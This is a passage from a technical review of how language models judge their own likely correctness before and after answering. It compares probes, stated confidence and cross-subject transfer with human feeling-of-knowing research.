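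If a separate monitor made the prospective judgements, damage to it would leave familiarity available for judging the answer. Post-answer AUROC would then stay at 0.80, whereas it would fall to 0.75 if a single monitor lost familiarity. A study of 14 patients could not detect such a small difference, but a language model can answer thousands of questions. With 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.01. A researcher could also test directly whether familiar wording still raises post-answer confidence once an intervention has stopped it from raising pre-answer confidence.

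### Predictions for language models

The three claims about people lead to the following predictions.

| Claim about people | What would match it in a model | What would count as its absence |
|---|---|---|
| The judgements depend on partly distinct brain regions | Pre-answer and post-answer confidence depend on different directions or components | The same directions and components serve both about equally well |
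| Damage can impair one judgement and spare the other | One intervention lowers AUROC mainly before the answer, and another mainly after it | Interventions strong enough to impair one judgement also impair the other |
| Retrospective confidence is more general across domains | Post-answer confidence retains more of its sensitivity in a new subject | Both judgements retain the same share |

In every case, concluding that a difference is absent requires a precise measurement as well as a non-significant result. Researchers could decide in advance to ignore differences in AUROC below 0.03, for example, and then show that the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

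To test for separate directions, a researcher can train a linear probe for confidence on hidden states from before the answer and test it on hidden states from after the answer. The probe may do badly because the model represents everything differently at the two positions. To check for this, the researcher can also train probes for something unrelated to confidence, such as the topic of the question. If those probes still work at the other position and the confidence probes don't, the change in position alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Even then, the separate directions might represent two cues that feed a single monitor, as in the example.

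Selective impairment is easier to test in models than in patients because a model can give both a prospective and a retrospective judgement about every question, so the two scores cover the same answers. Evidence of selective impairment should include a significant interaction between the intervention and the type of judgement, for the same reason as in patients. The researcher should also damage randomly chosen components to a similar extent, because any damage may disrupt one type of judgement more than the other.

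A fair comparison of domain generality uses the share of above-chance sensitivity that each probe keeps when the subject changes. Suppose two probes are trained on history questions. The pre-answer probe has an AUROC of 0.70 in history and 0.60 in arithmetic, and the post-answer probe has 0.80 and 0.65. The post-answer probe is better in both subjects and loses more in absolute terms, but both probes keep half of their sensitivity above the chance level of 0.50, so the human pattern would be absent.

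Theories of the feeling of knowing also predict how learning should affect a model's judgements. If a model's pre-answer judgement drew directly on its stored knowledge, the judgement should change along with that knowledge. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on factual questions and measured accuracy and the AUROC of the models' yes-or-no judgements before and after training. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six. In one small model, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

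This result would be expected if the judgement relied on cues that had once accompanied knowledge but no longer did. However, the training could also have disrupted the judging process or the way the model answers yes or no. Further training on the judgement alone raised AUROC above its original level in all seven models and preserved most of the gain in accuracy.

### Why the position of the damage matters

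Hidden states can't depend on later tokens. The hidden state that Kumaran and colleagues record at the line break after an answer can therefore reflect the question and the answer, but not the request for verification that follows. Likewise, intervening at that line break can't change a judgement the model made before answering.

If ablating the hidden state at the line break makes post-answer confidence uninformative, pre-answer confidence will still be exactly as accurate as before, because its tokens come before the line break. This would happen even if one mechanism produced both judgements, although the result looks like half of a double dissociation.

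Ablating a hidden state at one token is more like giving someone a magnetic pulse after they have made their prediction than like a brain lesion. A lesion is present both when the patient predicts and when the patient evaluates.

Ablating hidden states from the question could impair both pre-answer and post-answer confidence, because tokens in the answer and after it can use those states. If the ablation impairs only pre-answer confidence, post-answer confidence does not require what was removed.

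For a fairer comparison, a researcher can damage something that the model uses both before and after it answers. The model processes every token with the same weights (the numbers it learns in training), the same layers, and the same attention heads (units within a layer that gather information from selected earlier tokens). The researcher can switch off a head throughout the text, skip a layer, alter some weights, or remove one direction from every hidden state. The researcher then asks for pre-answer confidence in one run and post-answer confidence in another, so that the model can't use its earlier rating when giving the later one.

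Some asymmetry remains even if the two judgements share components. An attention head that mainly gathers information from the answer has nothing to gather before the model answers, so switching it off may impair only post-answer confidence. This would show that post-answer confidence uses the answer, which is expected. Finding a component that is active during both judgements but necessary for only one would be more informative.

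The damage should also leave the model's answers unchanged, because changing the answers changes what the model has to judge. Excluding the questions whose answers changed would bring back the problem from the patient studies, in which damage affects which items are included in the analysis. It is better to damage components that have little effect on the answers.

### A feeling-of-knowing test for models

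Researchers usually ask a model whether it will answer a question correctly, not whether it would recognise an answer it has just failed to produce. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) uses "FOK" (feeling of knowing) for a rating that a model gives before it tries to solve a problem. The paper draws on Nelson and Narens's framework, in which a quick feeling of knowing can determine whether a person starts to search memory at all. The closest human equivalent of the model's rating is therefore the rapid first judgement that Reder studied, not the judgement that follows a failed search.

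A faithful version of Hart's test would have these steps:

1. Ask the model an open question and allow it to say that it doesn't know. Keep the questions it fails, and analyse wrong answers separately from refusals.
2. With the failed attempt still in the text, ask how likely the model is to pick the right answer from four options. Do not show the options yet.
3. In a separate run, show the four options and record the model's choice. Repeat this with the options in different orders, in case the model favours a position.
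4. Ask for the model's confidence in its choice.
5. Calculate how well the prediction and the confidence rating each distinguish right choices from wrong ones.

Refusals and wrong answers need separate analyses because people have a much stronger feeling of knowing after giving a wrong answer than after giving none. The experimenter should also not tell the model that its answer was wrong. Koriat gives the example of someone who hesitates between Tel Aviv and Jerusalem as the capital of Israel and chooses Tel Aviv. If the experimenter says this is wrong and then asks for a feeling of knowing, the person can be almost certain of recognising the correct answer.

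No published study appears to have run this whole test on a language model, although several have run parts of it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, using both open and multiple-choice questions. Leading models could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when given the text that originally preceded them, but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they did not reason first. Models were worse at answering questions that reversed the usual direction of a fact, but no worse at recognising the answers. The researchers did not ask the models to predict what they would recognise.

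These questions could supply most of the materials for a faithful test. A failure rate of 25% to 33% corresponds to about 540 to 710 facts, far more than a person usually judges in Hart's procedure. Fewer would be usable, because Calderon and colleagues count a fact as recalled only if the model usually gets all four open questions about it right. A model may therefore answer some questions about a fact that counts as not recalled. The model must also fail to recognise enough of the answers. If it recognised nearly all of them, there would be almost nothing to predict, and the experimenter would need rarer facts or more plausible wrong options.

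Other studies confirm that models can fail to produce answers they can identify. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts but ranked it above every wrong candidate. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer. When the correct answer was two or more tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

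To check whether the token might just have helped the models guess, Sok and colleagues gave four of them either the correct first token or an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and that the model had given about the same probability. The models continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would be 50%. This suggests some recognition of the right answer, but Sok and colleagues did not ask the models for feeling-of-knowing judgments.

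*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) comes close to Hart's combination of failed recall and a choice among options. Three small models tried to name objects from descriptions. In a separate test, they were given the name and had to choose the right description from four. The author states that the study does not measure a feeling of knowing. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) tests models both before and after they respond, but its prospective part tests whether they adjust their strategy, not whether they can predict recognition.

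A faithful test could also help to separate the theories. To test cue familiarity, an experimenter could mention a question's key terms earlier in the prompt and see whether the model's predictions rise while its recognition does not improve. To test accessibility, the experimenter could use misleading questions, meaning ones to which the model gives many different wrong answers over repeated attempts. Koriat's list would not be enough, because questions that mislead people may not mislead the model. On an accessibility account, the model should overestimate its chance of recognising the answers to these questions, and its predictions should be a poor guide to which ones it will recognise. On a direct-access account, the predictions should be about as accurate as on other questions.

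## What models report, and what probes read, before and after an answer

Researchers have often asked models whether they will answer a question correctly and whether the answer they gave is correct, though without running Hart's whole procedure. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues introduced one estimate for "I know the answer" and another for "this answer is true". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues' models evaluated their own answers rather well and could learn to predict, before seeing any options, whether they knew an answer.

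### Confidence that models state

Kale compared the two judgements in seven models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are closed, so outsiders can see only the text these models produce. The other five are open and have 7 to 32 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and three sizes of Qwen3. The questions came from nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics.

Each model received three prompts per question. The first told it not to solve the problem but to consider its complexity, the number of steps needed and what might go wrong, and then to state its chance of success as a percentage. The second asked for an answer, and the third asked for the probability that this answer was correct. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65% of the total.

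In the open models, confidence stated after the answer had a higher AUROC than confidence stated before it in all 15 combinations of model and subject, but only by 0.02 to 0.08. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation across three random samples of the data, so the evidence is that all 15 go in the same direction. The closed models varied more. Claude's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79.

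Logic was the exception. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.77 before the answer to 0.70 after it, and GPT-5.4's barely changed. The fall could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can make a model falsely certain.

Kale and *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* both call the post-answer rating a judgement of learning, although it measures retrospective confidence. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that papers on language models often use metacognitive terms loosely.

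*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* also collected both ratings from nine models and found that accuracy rose with each rating. For one model, the post-answer rating alone had an AUROC of 0.745, and a classifier that combined both ratings reached 0.757. The pre-answer rating therefore seems to add little to the post-answer rating, though the test used only 100 problems, which is too few to measure a small gain.

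### The same questions in another language

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, October 2026) repeats the comparison for the two closed models. It lists different mathematics problems and uses one dataset per subject instead of three, but 22 of the 24 English-language AUROCs and calibration errors that both papers report match to within rounding, so it is not an independent replication.

The other two figures are calibration errors for logic. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. After Claude answers, its calibration error falls from 0.34 to 0.27 in the earlier paper but rises from 0.34 to 0.47 in the later one. The results therefore conflict on whether answering improved Claude's calibration on logic, though its AUROC fell in both papers.

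The later paper adds results in Marathi, an Indian language. Translating the English questions into Marathi changed calibration error by at most about 0.05. Native speakers wrote 201 new questions about local events, which were much harder for the models to judge.

| Model and questions | AUROC before the answer | AUROC after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, English trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, local Marathi questions | 0.52 | 0.58 |
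| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, local Marathi questions | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Both judgements became less accurate on local questions, and the advantage of answering first stayed about the same, so there is no evidence here that unfamiliar material harms one judgement more than the other. Kale points out that the local questions differ from the translated ones in more than their subject, so the drop may have other causes.

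Kale also had annotators classify 200 wrong answers. When the model had invented a fact, its average confidence fell only slightly, from 84% before answering to 76% afterwards.

### What hidden states add

In the July paper, Kale also trained linear probes on the open models' hidden states at the last token of each confidence request. The probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the stated percentages did, by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC before the answer and 0.07 to 0.15 after it, depending on the subject.

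Kale concludes that the hidden states contain information about correctness that the models do not fully express. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes because they learned from about a thousand examples labelled right or wrong, while the models stated their confidence without any such training.

The probes also show where in a model the information is easiest to find. Kale sampled every eighth layer up to layer 32. Of the three layers sampled in all five models (8, 16 and 24), layer 16 had the lowest average calibration error in every subject, both before and after the answer. On factual questions, its average AUROC was 0.71 before the answer and 0.77 after.

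The two profiles peaked in the same place, although sampling every eighth layer could easily miss a small shift. They might have peaked in different places if the two judgements depended on different layers, as they seem to depend on partly different brain regions in people. Kale also reports that calibration often gets worse in the final layers, but layer 32 is the last layer of the Llama model and only halfway through the largest Qwen model.

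Kale then tried to predict the post-answer probe's score from pre-answer hidden states. The procedure, called distillation, has three steps:

1. Train a probe on post-answer hidden states to predict whether each answer is correct.
2. Record the probability that this probe gives for each answer, such as 0.85.
3. Train a second linear predictor to estimate that probability from the pre-answer hidden states alone.

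Once trained, the second predictor needs only the question. Here are the average AUROCs for the five open models.

| Subject | Stated before | Stated after | Probe before | Distilled predictor | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

By these averages, distillation closed 58% of the gap between the two probes on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%. The figures might differ because Kale averaged separate percentages for each model, but Kale does not say so.

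Distillation cannot add information to the pre-answer hidden states. The distilled predictor is a weighted sum of the same numbers that the ordinary pre-answer probe uses, so better weights existed that ordinary training did not find. More than half of the apparent benefit of answering therefore came from a weakness in how the pre-answer probe was trained.

The labels are a likely cause, because a correct answer counts as 1 whether the model got it right easily or only barely. A post-answer probe might score the easy case 0.95 and the close one 0.55. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that graded targets significantly improved a pre-answer probe, which then did about as well as a post-answer probe trained on yes-or-no labels. Graded targets might have improved the post-answer probe too.

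Kale found that the distilled predictor was better calibrated than the ordinary pre-answer probe even when each had only 25 training examples. But the post-answer probe that supplied its targets was trained on the full training set, so the distilled predictor indirectly benefited from many more labels.

### How early the answer is settled

Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast events, largely settles both its forecast and its confidence before it writes any reasoning. Researchers can recover both by making it answer immediately. Using the spread of these immediate forecasts to decide which questions need reasoning cuts generated tokens by 30% to 47% without reducing accuracy. A pre-answer probe of such a model may therefore measure its confidence in a nearly finished answer.

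In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve various problems. On mathematics, models trained to reason often wrote out an attempted solution before saying whether they could solve the problem, so the confidence they reported was not really "pre-answer".

Fu and colleagues interrupted Qwen2.5-7B at successive points as it solved mathematics problems and asked whether it could solve each problem correctly. As the solution grew, the probability of "yes" moved towards 0 or 1 and increasingly predicted the model's final yes-or-no judgement. They compared these probabilities with that final judgement, not with whether the solution was correct, so the results show that the model became more certain but not whether its judgements became more accurate.

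In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On medical topics outside the training set, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy but at 0.94 with its consistency, which is how strongly it favoured one option over the others. It predicted success even when it consistently chose one wrong option. Koriat's students likewise had a strong feeling of knowing for questions that misled them, though they judged by what came to mind, whereas the model was given all the options.

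### Question difficulty

Any signal of a question's difficulty can predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Hidden states contain such a signal, and *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that most studies that use hidden states to predict success do not control for difficulty.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on 444 programming tasks. A probe on the last token of each task, before the model wrote any code, predicted whether the code would pass the tests with an AUROC of 0.88. The length of the task description alone gave 0.66. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from each dimension of the hidden states, the probe still reached 0.84.

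But the tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not control for tier. Suppose the tiers were equally common and the model solved 80%, 35% and 5% of the tasks in them. It would solve 40% overall, as the real model did, and a predictor that used only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.85.

Moran and Whiting tested whether a model's confidence contains information specific to that model. On factual questions, the 20 models gave largely the same judgments about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. When one model in a pair predicted that it would succeed on a question and the other did not, the more confident model was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for overall ability. A model's stated confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted its own.

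The same problem applies to Yoshida and colleagues' patients, who may have misjudged how hard each trial was rather than their own ability. A model that estimates difficulty well can have a respectable pre-answer AUROC without monitoring itself. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than simple features that included difficulty category, and that gain was within the noise.

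### When the text is as informative as the hidden states

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* has some of the most thorough controls. Its author, Jan Kirin, tested whether hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning could predict the eventual answer to a synthetic logic problem. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, runs each token through the same 48 layers in four passes, called loops.

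The choice of 48 tokens followed from an earlier mistake. Kirin had read everything up to the line where the model gives its final answer, and called the result a pre-answer signal. An audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. The new test excluded answers in which a conclusion appeared within the first 48 tokens.

On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76, while the probabilities of the tokens the model had written gave 0.52. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added features of each question to the comparison, such as the length of the proof it required. Token probabilities and question features together gave 0.68, the same as the hidden states alone. Combining all three gave 0.73, but the gain of 0.05 could be due to chance (95% interval −0.01 to 0.11).

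Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it was detecting something besides difficulty. However, a simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. Both may have been detecting haste. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, but in only 52% of the others.

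The same concern applies to probes that read finished answers. In Kirin's tests on school mathematics, three measures of the solution's length alone had an AUROC of 0.69. Kale's post-answer probes could also use the answer's length and wording, and Kale did not compare them with a classifier given only the text. Some of the advantage of answering may therefore come from information that any reader could find in the answer.

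### Asking changes what there is to read

Kale's probes read hidden states at the end of a request for confidence, and the request itself may change those states. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in *Don't Ask* with probes for four affective states, such as wellbeing and interest, in eight models. They applied the probes during a conversation, asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9, and applied the probes again as it began to reply.

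The question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the model's previous reply shifted them just as much. The ratings were weakly related to the probe scores from before the question and more closely to those from after it. Steering the hidden states along a probe's direction usually changed the rating, so the models seemed to use that information, but mostly as it was after the question had changed it.

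Martorell and Bianchi did not study confidence, but something similar happens with token probabilities, a common measure of confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) scored the same answers in different contexts. Their probabilities had an AUROC of 0.78 in the prompt that produced the answers, 0.73 after the word "Guess", and 0.57 with little context.

Only the first of Kale's two requests tells the model to think about complexity and possible failures. Part of the difference between the pre-answer and post-answer probes may come from those instructions rather than the answer.

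A researcher can avoid this by reading hidden states before making any request. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) probes them at the end of the question, and Kumaran and colleagues probe them at the line break after the answer. The answer's own tokens may be a better place than either, since *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) found that information about correctness is concentrated there.

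### The missing transfer test

Probes that are accurate before and after the answer could both be reading the same signal, so their accuracy does not show that a model has two. On factual questions, Kale's probes had AUROCs of 0.70 before the answer and 0.76 after it. If the scores follow normal distributions, a single signal with about a quarter less noise after the answer would produce this difference.

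The distilled predictor shows that pre-answer hidden states partly predict the post-answer probe's score. This would be true if the hidden states before and after the answer contained the same signal, but also if they contained separate signals that both reflected difficulty, so the result does not settle the question either.

The direct test is to train a probe at one position and test it at the other, but Kale tested probes only at the position where they were trained. Most of the data for this test already exist, since the hidden states at both positions come from the same models, layers and questions. Kale compressed each hidden state to 128 numbers before training, so the test would need to use the same compression at both positions.

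Kirin's study comes close, because it takes probes trained to rank finished answers by quality on one loop and tests them on another. Probes trained on the fourth loop worked nearly as well on the first loop as probes trained on the first. Probes trained on the first loop did much worse on the fourth loop than probes trained on the fourth. The second result alone suggests that the two loops represent quality differently, but Kirin's explanation is that the direction is largely the same in both and the signal is weaker in the first, so a probe trained on the first loop estimates the direction poorly.

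A pre-answer probe could easily fail after the answer even if the two signals share a direction, since distillation shows that Kale's ordinary pre-answer probes were poorly fitted. Before concluding that the signals differ, a researcher would also need to test a post-answer probe on pre-answer hidden states. If it worked, that would point to a shared direction.

A high cosine between two directions in a model's hidden states can be misleading. The cosine is the usual measure of similarity, and it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found a cosine of 0.785 between two directions related to whether models change their answers when challenged, but withdrew the result because randomly shuffling the labels also produced cosines of 0.6 to 0.9. This happened because the numbers in a hidden state are strongly correlated with one another. The paper relied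 instead on a transfer test, in which a probe trained on questions the model had first answered wrongly also worked on questions it had answered correctly.

Two probes can also have a low cosine even when they read the same signal at the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions, and the two least similar versions typically had a cosine of only about 0.83. The difference between the average hidden states of the two classes was much more stable, with a cosine of 0.99.

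Controlling for difficulty requires several answers to each question. Kale's models always chose the most probable token, so they gave only one. Suppose a model instead answers each question ten times by sampling and gets only some of the ten right. The hidden states over the question are the same every time, so a pre-answer probe gives all ten answers the same score, and its AUROC within the question is exactly 0.5.

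After the answer, the hidden states differ, so the same probe can give the ten answers different scores. There are three informative outcomes.

| How the pre-answer probe performs on post-answer hidden states | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| It separates right from wrong answers both across questions and within a question | One direction carries the forecast and is updated by the answer |
| It works across questions but not within a question | The direction carries difficulty, and the model evaluates the answer in some other way, if at all |
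| It fails at both, and so does the reverse transfer, while probes for the topic still transfer | The two judgements use different directions |

For the second and third outcomes, the researcher would also need a probe, trained on hidden states from after the answer, that can tell correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Without one, the researcher couldn't rule out that the hidden states contain no evaluation of the answer. The same pairs of answers should also be given to a classifier that sees only the text, since Kirin's results show that it may do as well as the probe.

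## Whether model confidence carries over between subject areas

In people, retrospective confidence seems to carry over between kinds of memory better than the feeling of knowing does, although only one study directly supports this. The equivalent question for models is whether confidence that predicts correct answers in history also predicts them in arithmetic, and whether that depends on if the model gives its confidence before or after answering.

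### Two meanings of domain generality

Psychologists test domain generality by correlating people's metacognitive sensitivity on one task with their sensitivity on another. Researchers who study models usually train a probe on one subject area and then test it on another in the same model, without retraining it.

These methods can give opposite answers. Suppose every model has unrelated directions in its hidden states for confidence about history and about arithmetic, but larger models have less noise in both. Models with more informative confidence about history would also have more informative confidence about arithmetic, but a probe trained on one subject would not transfer to the other. Now suppose every model uses a single direction for both subjects, but some models have noisier signals for history and others for arithmetic. Probes would transfer, but scores on the two subjects would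 not correlate across models.

A model's confidence may be more informative in some subjects than in others, but this does not show that it is domain-specific in either sense, because mistakes about science might be harder for every model to detect than mistakes about sport. Some researchers call confidence domain-specific on this evidence alone. Liu and colleagues cite evidence of this kind in their survey, though they treat the question as open.

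### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden state at the end of each trivia question, before it wrote anything. They averaged the hidden states separately for the questions the model answered correctly and for the rest, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. They then applied the probe unchanged to five other sets of questions.

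For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on a separate program's numerical summary of each question's text, and asked the models to state their confidence. Here are the average AUROCs across the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
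| When a notable person was born | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Who won an Olympic gold medal | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did slightly better than the probe on trivia but much worse on most other questions. The hidden states therefore contain a signal that carries over better than anything the classifier learned from the wording.

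Probes trained on trivia questions predicted correctness well on simple arithmetic, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, and failed only on word problems, where AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal does not extend to mathematical reasoning, and suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may correspond to different directions in the hidden states. Given the arithmetic results, the divide may instead be between questions that take one step and questions that take several. The hidden states do contain some information about success on word problems, because probes trained on those problems classified 65% to 67% of them correctly, whereas the trivia probes did no better than chance.

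The trivia direction may partly track how familiar a question's subject is. When Mistral 7B, one of the models, gave people's birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A question about A. A. Milne also scored highly, although the model's answer was ten years off. Familiarity would help predict success on questions about people and cities, but not on a word problem about someone selling hair clips. This explanation would parallel the cue-familiarity account of the feeling of knowing, though a few examples from one model are weak evidence that the direction tracks familiarity.

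Probes trained on the narrower datasets carried over less reliably than the trivia probe. Trivia covers many topics, which probably stops a probe from relying on cues specific to one kind of question.

### Probes that read the answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2025) found that correctness probes transfer between similar tasks but not between different kinds of task, which led to the claim that the probes are specific to a skill. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, October 2026) offers a geometric explanation. The researchers gave five models with 1 to 8 billion weights a question followed by a candidate answer. They took the average difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect candidates, usually from 50 questions. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose hidden state lay furthest in the direction of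 that average difference.

Armstrong and colleagues found directions for school science, biology and questions about common misconceptions. Most pairs of directions had a cosine between −0.17 and 0.17, and none exceeded 0.31. They conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness almost independently.

Their own transfer results fit this poorly. In the smaller Qwen model, the science and biology directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16. Yet on biology questions, choosing answers with the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate than the usual method of choosing the candidate with the highest model probability. Using the direction trained on biology was no more accurate than the usual method.

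Noise also makes directions look less similar than they are. In the smaller Llama model, the average difference for science was 8.1 times as long as the typical spread between questions in a single dimension. The model's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, so with 50 questions noise alone would produce a length of about √(2048/50), or 6.4. The expected cosine between two separate estimates of the same science direction is therefore at most about

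(8.1² − 6.4²) / 8.1² = 0.38

The same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.35 for the larger Llama model and 0.55 to 0.7 for the other three. Armstrong and colleagues report that the directions are most separate in the larger Llama, but that model also has the lowest ceiling. The biology direction is probably noisier still, because it came from only 10 to 30 questions. Noise probably does not explain all the near-zero cosines, but they are much weaker evidence of separate directions than they appear.

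The misconceptions provide better evidence. The science direction improved accuracy on them by 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models, while a direction trained on misconceptions improved it by 38 to 45. The science direction also made the models 11 to 27 points worse at choosing the most plausible end to a sentence. But in two of these three models, a direction trained on sentence endings also did worse than the usual method, so there may have been little signal to find.

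The model did not write these candidates itself, so the directions may reflect recognition of correct statements more than confidence. When Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among five answers a model had written to each trivia question, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%. They attribute the drop to the answers being longer and less uniform.

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes at the line break after a model's own answer to predict whether the model would accept that answer when asked to check it. One task was trivia, and the other was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The probe trained on the sentence task had an AUROC of 0.93 on trivia, close to the 0.99 of the probe trained on trivia. On the sentence task, the trivia probe reached only 0.59, compared with 0.87 for the probe trained on that task. If the two tasks relied on unrelated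 directions in the model's activations, both probes should have failed to transfer. The trivia probe may instead combine a shared signal with cues that only trivia provides.

Probes can transfer well within mathematics. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used probes that read a model's hidden states while it is still reasoning. A probe trained on school word problems worked nearly as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. But probes don't always transfer between sets of similar questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, correctness probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when they were moved between three datasets. The probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse, on average, than that guess.

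### What success or failure of transfer can show

A probe can fail on a new subject even if the model uses the same signal there, because the probe may also have learned cues specific to its training subject. Training on several subjects should reduce this problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on some kinds of dishonesty failed on other kinds of true and false statement, but a probe trained on every kind worked on all of them. The paper concludes that a general direction for truthfulness exists. However, a probe that combined several unrelated directions could also work on every kind of statement it was trained on.

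Leaving the tested subject area out of training is more informative. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. This raised AUROC by 0.23 to 0.42 compared with training on one dataset, in the three models for which the paper details the gains. The datasets must therefore share some signal.

The signal that transfers between subjects might not be internal to the model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that ten features of the visible answer transferred at least as well as hidden-state probes. They also found that unreliable automatic marking can create a signal that transfers. For example, if the marking program wrongly rejects long answers in every subject, a probe that detects length will seem to predict correctness in every subject.

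### Confidence across models and subjects

Faulty marking of this kind affected one of the largest behavioural studies, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026). The study put 8,000 factual questions to four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at seven settings of randomness, for a total of 224,000 trials. It measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

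An earlier version of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Cacioli has withdrawn this claim. The marking program often missed correct answers inside longer sentences. Human checks found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. With better marking, the correlation was −0.80 on one set of questions and 0.00 on the other. With four models, even −0.80 could easily be due to chance.

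The corrected results still show differences between subjects. Cacioli measured what share of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right was removed by knowing the model's confidence. Science and technology had the lowest score in all four models. Cacioli calls this domain-specificity, but the same results suggest generality in the sense used for people, because the models ranked similarly across subjects. Gemma had the least informative confidence in all six subjects, and the base version of Llama had the most informative in four. The rank correlation between two subjects averaged 0.80, but this comes from only four models, and all the questions were factual.

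A larger sample gives a weaker correlation. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions in six subject groups and had them rate their confidence after each answer. Average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects (0.75) and lowest for formal reasoning and natural science (both about 0.66). Correlating the published scores across models gives an average of a little over 0.5 between subject groups, or about 0.3 without four Gemma 3 models whose confidence was close to uninformative throughout.

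Noise probably lowers these correlations, because a model's score in a group typically depended on only about 20 wrong answers. Differences in ability may raise them, because AUROC does not correct for accuracy. Cacioli also compared individual subjects, such as law and medicine, and found an average correlation of 0.17 whether or not the two subjects belonged to the same group. There is therefore no sign that models have separate monitoring abilities for these six groups.

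*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training two models to state their confidence more accurately also helped on new subjects and answer formats. The improvement carried over less well to other kinds of confidence judgement.

### Why the meta-d' ratio does not suit open questions

The meta-d'/d' ratio normally separates self-monitoring from ability, but it needs a two-choice task, so Cacioli stopped using it for open-ended questions. Researchers can treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two choices, but then d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio will be close to 1 however good the model's self-monitoring is.

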